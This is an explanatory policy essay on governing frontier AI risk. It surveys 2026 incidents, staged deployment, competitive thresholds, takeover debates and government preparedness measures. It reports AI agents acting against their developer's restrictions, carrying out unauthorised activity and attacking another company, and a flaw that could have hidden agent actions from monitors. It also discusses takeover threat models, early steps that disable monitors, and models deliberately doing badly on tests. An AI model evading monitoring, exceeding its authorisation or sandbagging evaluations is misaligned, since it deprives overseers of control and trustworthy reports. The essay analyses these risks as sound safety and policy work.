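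The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that the outside reviewers METR and Redwood Research had discovered several new vulnerabilities in OpenAI's internal systems, including one that agents could have used to keep hundreds of their actions from being monitored. OpenAI said it had patched all the vulnerabilities that affected its production safeguards, but the reviewers had not verified this. The company had also told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents. It found these incidents in a review that it began after July, so many had presumably gone unrecognised at the time.

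The problem extends beyond one company. Anthropic and Meta have said that their models broke into real systems during testing before release, according to Axios. The Decoder reports that METR documented dozens of further incidents across all the major AI companies and wants companies to log them systematically and investigate the worst. California has sued OpenAI, alleging that the Hugging Face incident was one of 80 that showed a loss of control. The 80 alleged incidents may differ greatly in severity.

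Better access for outsiders could make failures more visible. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* describes an agreement that lets METR and three other evaluators work inside OpenAI with access to models, training data and monitoring systems. One of them, Apollo Research, will study whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether existing safeguards would detect it. Its findings could be more informative than another test that finds no problems, because they would show how far such results can be trusted.

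In 2026, OpenAI's checks before release delayed, restricted or stopped several models. But the most serious incident the company disclosed came from a model that was never due for release, so a procedure that starts with the first outside users would have missed it.

### Stages inside the company

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) now treats research, use by employees and outside release as separate stages, with a safety review before each move. During research, OpenAI relies heavily on isolation and monitoring because it can't yet trust the model's behaviour. That behaviour matters more later, when the model gets broader access. Before employees could use Astra, it had to undergo an alignment check, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

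Use by employees is a less cautious step than it seems. It involves fewer people than a public release, but each copy of the model may be able to do more damage. IT之家 explains that employees can give a model access to workplace messages, code and internal systems as well as the internet. A customer who asks the same model to edit a document gives it access to far less. A model that is good at AI research may also be most valuable to its developer inside the company, so the developer might use it for months before releasing it, or never release it.

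OpenAI has built a control system that can stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of a command. This would help once somebody has noticed a failure, but in the summer OpenAI took weeks to understand what was happening. Monitoring is meant to shorten that delay, but OpenAI estimates that it adds roughly 20 percent to the computing power used to run the monitored models. A company in a close race will be tempted to save some of that computing power by monitoring less.

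### Thresholds under competition

A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. In earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic promised to pause development if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place. It replaced the policy in February 2026 and, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In 2025, OpenAI had similarly allowed itself to adjust its requirements if another company released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

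The risk that a careless rival will carry on is a sensible reason for such exceptions. But they apply when competition is closest, which is also when a company has the strongest incentive to take risks. If two companies are level, each can cite the other as its reason not to stop, even if both would prefer that both stopped.

The pauses of 2026 show that competition doesn't always prevent restraint. OpenAI stopped some of its work for two weeks in the summer and 11 days in the autumn. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), Anthropic delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks and described the decision as unrelated to any safety incident. But these pauses were short, so they provide little evidence that a company would stop for a year, which a much more dangerous system might require.

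OpenAI says its autumn pause put it at a competitive disadvantage, and that it didn't know whether other companies had comparable standards. InfoCom reports that OpenAI's leaders have proposed shared capability thresholds, with each company showing that it has adequate safeguards before its models cross one. OpenAI suggests basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text and is closely related to the loss in scaling laws. Its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that perplexity figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders also can't verify the figures OpenAI has published so far. A company that can't tell whether its rivals have crossed a shared threshold is unlikely to stop because of it.

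OpenAI's proposed criteria for the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor what a model is doing. This addresses one of the main weaknesses of staged deployment, and Astra's reduced monitorability shows that the criteria could be hard to meet.

### Is there only one try?

After every incident so far, people have been able to fix the system and try again. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Eliezer Yudkowsky argued that this will stop being true once a system can take control from humanity. If such a system turns out to be hostile, nobody will be able to correct the mistake. Developers therefore have to succeed on the first critical try, with a system that, unlike any they have tested, can take control.

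In their book, Yudkowsky and Soares compare the problem to launching a space probe, which engineers can test on the ground but can't bring back for repairs. Engineers have often succeeded on the first attempt, so a single try isn't hopeless. But they understand gravity and rocket engines far better than anyone understands advanced AI, and they still lose some probes to simple mistakes. In 1999, NASA lost the Mars Climate Orbiter because one piece of software used imperial units and another used metric.

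Paul Christiano gave the gradualist reply in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022). He accepted that the first critical try has to succeed but argued that developers can still learn useful things from earlier failures, by studying deception and cheating in weaker systems, trying out remedies and seeing which ones keep working as the systems improve. The Hugging Face incident partly supports him. Agents cooperated against their developer's restrictions long before they were capable of taking over, many of them wrote down what they were doing, and OpenAI built new tests from the results.

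The disagreement depends partly on when a hostile system would first act. Suppose five successive generations of such a system would have a 1, 3, 10, 30 and 60 percent chance of taking control if they tried. If the first generation tries, it has a 99 percent chance of failing, which would give people a warning. If no system tries until it is more likely than not to succeed, the fifth generation makes the first attempt, with a 60 percent chance of success.

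Fake opportunities to take control could help, because a system that wrongly believed it could succeed would reveal its intentions by trying. A pessimist will answer that a system capable of taking control may also be good at recognising a trap. Researchers can partly check this by measuring how often current models recognise traps, but a system that hides its intentions might also hide this ability.

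Gradualists can also point out that taking control would probably require many steps. If there were ten steps, and monitors had an independent 20 percent chance of catching each one, they would catch at least one about 89 percent of the time (1 − 0.8¹⁰). The calculation fails if an early step disables the monitors. The flaw at OpenAI that could have hidden hundreds of agents' actions shows that this could realistically happen, although outside reviewers found the flaw.

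Developers can therefore use stages to learn a lot about systems too weak to take control, but the case for the final step has to rest on an argument that those results carry over to systems strong enough to do so. Barrett and colleagues tried out their method for assessing understanding on the argument of Yudkowsky and Soares's book. They suggest that a safety argument can rest on direct measurements of the system when uncertainty is low, but may have to rest on theory when uncertainty is very high. They add that if people can't understand a highly advanced AI, that may be useful to know. If developers can't explain why a system's good behaviour would continue once it had the power to take over, they have a reason not to take the final step, however well the earlier stages went.

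## What can governments prepare before the uncertainty resolves?

A developer may take the final step even when it has good reason not to, so someone outside the company has to be able to stop it. Governments are the obvious candidates because only they can make every company in a country obey the same rule. But they know less about AI than the companies do, and they often take years to pass a law or staff an agency.

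### Too early or too late

Governments that act early on AI may lock in rules that don't work, but if they wait for firm evidence, they may act only after the harm is done. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector* calls this the "evidence dilemma", a phrase it takes from the *International AI Safety Report 2026*.

Winter and Bullock give examples of early rules based on wrong guesses about how technology would develop. In 1992 the US Congress passed a law about home taping, and personal computers made most of it obsolete almost at once. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, an AI safety bill that covered only models costing more than $100 million to train, but the governor vetoed it. A few months later DeepSeek released a leading model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier experiments,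 but the bill's threshold would still have become outdated.

Officials can also react too late because they underestimate steady growth. For over a decade, the International Energy Agency kept predicting that solar power's growth would level off, while the industry grew by roughly 25 percent a year, doubling about every three years. If a government agency needs three years to hire experts and learn to test AI models, but starts only when the danger is unmistakable and a year away, it will be ready two years too late.

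### Radical optionality

Winter and Bullock's answer, which they call radical optionality, is to avoid heavy regulation for now while spending almost without limit on the ability to regulate well later. They make four assumptions:

- There is a real possibility of transformative AI within ten years.
- Nobody knows what it will be able to do, what its risks and benefits will be, or how best to handle them.
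- A technology with such large military uses will need some government oversight in the end.
- Building the institutions for that oversight takes years.

The last assumption matters most to the argument for starting now. If a government could build a competent regulator in six months, it would lose little by waiting.

Most of their measures give governments information. Reporting rules would make companies share information such as safety test results privately with an agency, and transparency rules would make them publish whatever isn't sensitive. Whistleblower laws would protect employees who warn the government of a serious danger, even if no one has broken a law. California's SB 53, a 2025 law on the most advanced AI models, gives special protection only to staff whose job is to assess or manage catastrophic risks, so an engineer who comes across a danger by chance wouldn't get it.

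They also want Congress to give the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), the federal body that tests AI models, a legal basis and more money. Its British counterpart has about ten times its funding. Industry experts could form a reserve for the government to call on in an emergency. To avoid SB 1047's problem, legislatures would let an agency define which models a law covers and update the definition.

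Finally, governments would help companies protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. Anyone who steals the weights can run the model without the developer's safeguards, and no regulator can then recall it.

### How light is the burden?

Winter and Bullock claim that these measures would burden companies only negligibly. The claim is convincing for reporting. They say that a rule the Biden administration proposed, and the government later abandoned, would have required about five companies to send one email each every few months. They concede that outside audits are somewhat more burdensome.

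The claim is weakest for security. Protecting weights against a foreign intelligence service could be expensive and slow down research. Winter and Bullock keep the burden small by making the standards voluntary, though they suggest requiring compliance from companies that want federal grants or contracts. A company that doesn't want grants or contracts could refuse to follow the standards, and its weights might be the ones that thieves take.

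Taxpayers would pay for most of this preparation. Winter and Bullock argue that even if a measure has a 95 percent chance of achieving nothing, a 5 percent chance of some positive effect would justify the money a thousand times over. For that to be true of a $1 billion programme, success would have to be worth $20 trillion, since a 5 percent chance of $20 trillion is worth $1 trillion on average. Preventing a catastrophe could conceivably be worth that much, but "some positive effect" might only mean a slightly better regulation.

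Critics also worry that a government with more capacity to regulate will find reasons to use it. Winter and Bullock agree that this concern is legitimate and rely on elected politicians to supervise the agencies. They deliberately leave out a power to close companies down, which would be easier to abuse than the measures they propose.

### Preparations that depend on a date

Sarma and colleagues sort policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. Some are useful whether it comes in 2030, in 2050 or through a completely different kind of AI. They include technical experts in government, the ability to test AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums where countries can coordinate. Others depend on timing: strict near-term safety requirements make sense only if transformative AI will arrive soon, and a wait-and-see policy on jobs makes sense only if there will be time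 to react.

They also match policies to different kinds of evidence. Security policy should respond when a system first shows a dangerous ability, even if nobody outside the company can use it yet. Policies for workers can respond to actual job losses and wage changes, but the programs to help them have to be in place beforehand, because expanding unemployment insurance and retraining takes years of legislation and administration.

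A common argument for preparing early is that preparing too little is much worse than preparing too much. If transformative AI arrives in the early 2030s and governments aren't ready, companies may deploy dangerous systems without safeguards. If it arrives in 2050, governments will have paid early for experts and testing centres that were useful anyway.

Sarma and colleagues also give the case against the argument from unequal costs. Money spent on speculative dangers can't go to present ones. Badly designed rules can favour large companies over start-ups, hinder defensive uses of AI and discourage research, and nobody can count the inventions that people never pursued. Taken to extremes, the argument could justify almost any precaution.

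Both arguments can be right, because they are mostly about different kinds of preparation. Hiring evaluators a decade early does little harm, but restricting a technology for a decade may do considerable harm. The inequality is therefore a good reason to build capacity but a much weaker reason to impose restrictions.

### One trigger, from measurement to decision

Sarma and colleagues suggest two observations that should make governments reconsider plans based on a late arrival. One is AI systems completing software projects of several weeks on their own. The other is AI automating more than half of AI research. A government could turn the software example into a trigger like this, with invented details:

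| Part of the trigger | Example |
|---|---|
| Indicator | Share of two-week software projects that a model completes without help |
| Threshold | 80 percent |
| Who measures it | CAISI, with access to models before release |
| What follows | Within 30 days, the government publicly decides whether the largest training runs need its approval |

The trigger might come with little warning. In May 2026, the longest tasks that a model could complete with 80 percent reliability took a skilled person about 3.1 hours. Reaching two working weeks, or 80 hours, would take about 4.7 doublings. That is 19 months if the length doubles every four months and 33 months if it doubles every seven. A government that waited for the trigger before hiring evaluators, perhaps until the end of 2027, would be starting very late.

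The measurement could also fail. METR warned in *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026) that its tasks couldn't reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, a fifth of the length needed here, so CAISI would need new projects. Chance would also affect the results. With 20 projects, a model that really succeeds 70 percent of the time would have a 24 percent chance of reaching the threshold, and one that succeeds 85 percent of the time would have a 17 percent chance of missing it. With 100 projects, these error rates fall to about 2 and 7 percent, but having a skilled person do each project once for comparison would take 200 working weeks. A developer might also keep its strongest model from the testers, or the model might deliberately do badly.

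Mengesha (2026), in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies*, explains that false alarms damage the credibility of institutions that rely on triggers and create pressure to relax the standard, while missed alarms let harm build up. Monitoring of the indicators also dwindles to occasional check-ins unless someone keeps paying for it.

Even an accurate trigger may not change policy. Sarma and colleagues warn against treating indicators as automatic trip wires. AI systems have already passed professional exams and beaten tests that were meant to last for years, and no single milestone changed policy dramatically. Sarma and colleagues think people can't specify thresholds well in advance or foresee the right response. *Governing frontier general-purpose AI in the public sector*, by contrast, proposes that triggers automatically lead to stricter controls, or even suspension of an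 AI system.

Nothing obliged anyone to respond to earlier milestones, so the lack of response supports automatic triggers more than Sarma and colleagues allow. But they are right that a fixed response could be a bad one. The example in the table therefore requires a public decision by a deadline but leaves the content of that decision open.

### The case for letting legislatures wait

Option value can also be an argument against regulating early. Rinehart (2025), in *The Value of Waiting*, argues that a regulator who hasn't acted holds a real option, the finance term for a right to act later without an obligation to. A new rule uses up some of that flexibility, so its benefits have to make up for the loss. He adds that the United States already has more than 500 federal regulations, standards and other documents relevant to AI, as well as consumer protection and product recall powers.

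Suppose a legislature is considering a rule that has a 60 percent chance of suiting the technology and bringing 10 units of benefit, and a 40 percent chance of doing 10 units of harm. Enacting it now has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If waiting two years would show whether the rule suits the technology but reduce the benefit to 8, waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 8 = 4.8, so the legislature should wait.

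This assumes that the legislature can act when the two years are up. Winter and Bullock point out that Congress enacted only 27 laws in 2023. If the chance of passing the rule in time is below about 42 percent, waiting is worth less than 2. The calculation also assumes that a bad rule is hard to remove. If the law expired automatically after doing only 2 of damage, enacting it now would be worth 5.2, slightly more than waiting.

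Winter and Bullock agree with Rinehart that regulation is hard to undo, but they disagree with him about what it takes to keep the option open. Rinehart says that for existential risks "detection is more important than prevention", and a government can't detect much without reports, tests and people who understand them. He makes a good case against detailed early rules for how companies build AI, but gives little reason to reject the duty to send an email every few months.

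The argument also applies to laws that stop other legislatures from acting. Congress has considered preempting state AI laws, which means overriding them with federal law or forbidding them. Winter and Bullock object to a broad ban on state laws with no federal rules in their place, because Congress would find the ban hard to reverse. Keith (2026), in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, quotes a Utah legislator on a proposal to preempt state laws for three years: "Three years is a lifetime in AI." The technology industry replies that conflicting state rules are expensive, especially for small companies.

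### Resilience

Governments can also prepare by making society better at absorbing harm from AI, whatever form it takes. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend this in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They oppose trying to limit powerful AI to a few organisations, because such limits are hard to enforce and leave everyone dependent on a few companies and exposed to their failures. They would put most defences outside the model. Email filters can block a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI wrote it, and software companies can use AI to find their own security flaws before attackers do.

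They also support incident reporting and whistleblower protection, so much of their programme overlaps with Winter and Bullock's, even though they are far more sceptical about superintelligence. This overlap makes these measures good candidates for robust options.

Mengesha similarly argues for preparing for failures that prevention misses. If safeguards stop 99 percent of serious failures, and the failures are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 gets through is about 63 percent. He proposes a public registry in which AI companies, cloud providers, operators of critical infrastructure and government agencies say in advance what they would do in specified emergencies. Each could then see gaps in the others' plans, and a company might forfeit a deposit if it broke its promise. He cites climate experiments in which people stopped contributing to a common defence when they didn't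 know the threshold for disaster, partly because they no longer expected others to contribute.

Resilience works only if people survive the failure and can still respond. Bostrom, Dafoe and Flynn (2020), in *Public Policy and Superintelligent AI*, consider the possibility that superintelligence leads to the discovery of a weapon that is cheap, easy to build and able to destroy humanity. They think stopping or containing such a weapon could require extreme new forms of global agreement and surveillance, which better email filters and backup systems can't replace. They assume superintelligence rather than argue that it is likely, so their scenario shows a limit of resilience but isn't evidence that resilience will fail.

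### Is capacity enough without power?

Suppose a government adopts everything on Winter and Bullock's list, and a whistleblower reports that a company is about to run a system it can't control. The agency has good information and experts who understand it, but nothing on the list allows it to stop the company.

Winter and Bullock left out broader emergency powers because governments might use them to punish opponents or entrench themselves. They cite the dispute between the US Department of War and Anthropic. They say the government appeared to punish a domestic company for its position in a contract negotiation, using powers meant for foreign adversaries and wartime emergencies. But they acknowledge that people might want the government to be able to take the same kinds of action quickly in a real emergency. They also accept that preparation may no longer be enough if transformative AI is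 imminent and the dangers are appearing.

People who expect superintelligence within a few years will find that concession too small, since a legislature may not have time to create a new power once everyone agrees it is needed. Sarma and colleagues admit that if the shortest credible timelines are right, many of the preparations they recommend won't be ready in time. They conclude that governments should start immediately and prioritise what they can do quickly. Creating a legal power to suspend a dangerous system could be quicker than a long hiring programme, though a legislature would have to limit that power carefully, for example by making each order expire unless a court renews it.

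### What exists in December 2026

Governments in Europe and the United States have more ways to learn about advanced AI than to stop it:

| Measure | Status | What it gives governments |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act and its code of practice | In force | Information, and authority over models on the EU market |
| California's SB 53 | In force | Mainly information |
| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Mainly information |
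| US testing of models before release | Voluntary for companies | Information, if companies take part |
| White House Accord | Voluntary | Neither, though its audits may produce information |
| Super Intelligence Force | At work on a report | Advice, but no new authority |
| FRONTIER Act | Bill before Congress | Would give information and authority |

The EU's code of practice asks companies for a detailed safety framework and a report on each model, and some of these documents go to the European AI Office. Since August 2026, the European Commission has also been able to use Article 93 of the AI Act to require a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. But this power mainly covers models on the European market, so it would probably have done little about the model behind most of the Hugging Face attack, a research model that OpenAI never planned to release.

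The laws in California and New York mainly require companies to publish safety policies like those they already wrote voluntarily. They require less detail than the EU does. WXXI News's *NYS commission examining AI impacts on workforce* (2026) gives the start date for New York's law.

At the federal level, Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) reports that President Trump ordered a voluntary system in June for examining the most advanced models before release. In September, six companies signed the Accord, promising internal controls, teams to check them, outside auditors and an independent committee to review the audits. According to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci* (2026), the companies have agreed to set up the teams and hire the auditors by the end of 2026, and want the committee to meet by 31 January 2027. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments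 In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the Accord has no formal enforcement mechanism.

Baker Botts also describes a Federal Trade Commission investigation that is expected to compel AI executives to testify and hand over documents. This supports Rinehart's point that existing law gives governments some tools. But the investigation began after companies' models had caused trouble, and it concerns consumer protection and unfair practices, not whether a new model is safe to run.

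The Super Intelligence Force, a group of senior officials, has 120 days to report to the president. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, its charter includes the question of whether AI companies should have to tell the government about security breaches. Federal officials are therefore still considering whether to impose a requirement that Winter and Bullock regard as one of the easiest first steps.

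The FRONTIER Act would go much further. According to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), it would require incident reports, independent audits and safety assessments, and would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that "presents an imminent catastrophic risk". A separate proposal, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require companies to be able to shut down their systems, and would let the homeland security secretary order a shutdown after certain catastrophic incidents.

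When the FRONTIER Act's sponsors published a draft in June, a safety group complained that it did too little about advanced AI, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026). Lori Trahan, a Democratic sponsor, is now rewriting it. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) reports that her version would let states keep stronger laws. Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) says her Republican co-author hasn't yet accepted the changes. The president, who favours letting the companies police themselves, could also veto the bill.

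As introduced, the bill covers only developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations. Like the training limits in the draft treaty, this threshold would miss a growing number of capable models as better methods reduce the computing needed to train them, so someone would have to keep updating it.

The emergency power would also depend on the capacity that Winter and Bullock want to build. The secretary could suspend a model only after finding that the risk is imminent and catastrophic, and even OpenAI took a week in July to learn that its agents had attacked another company.
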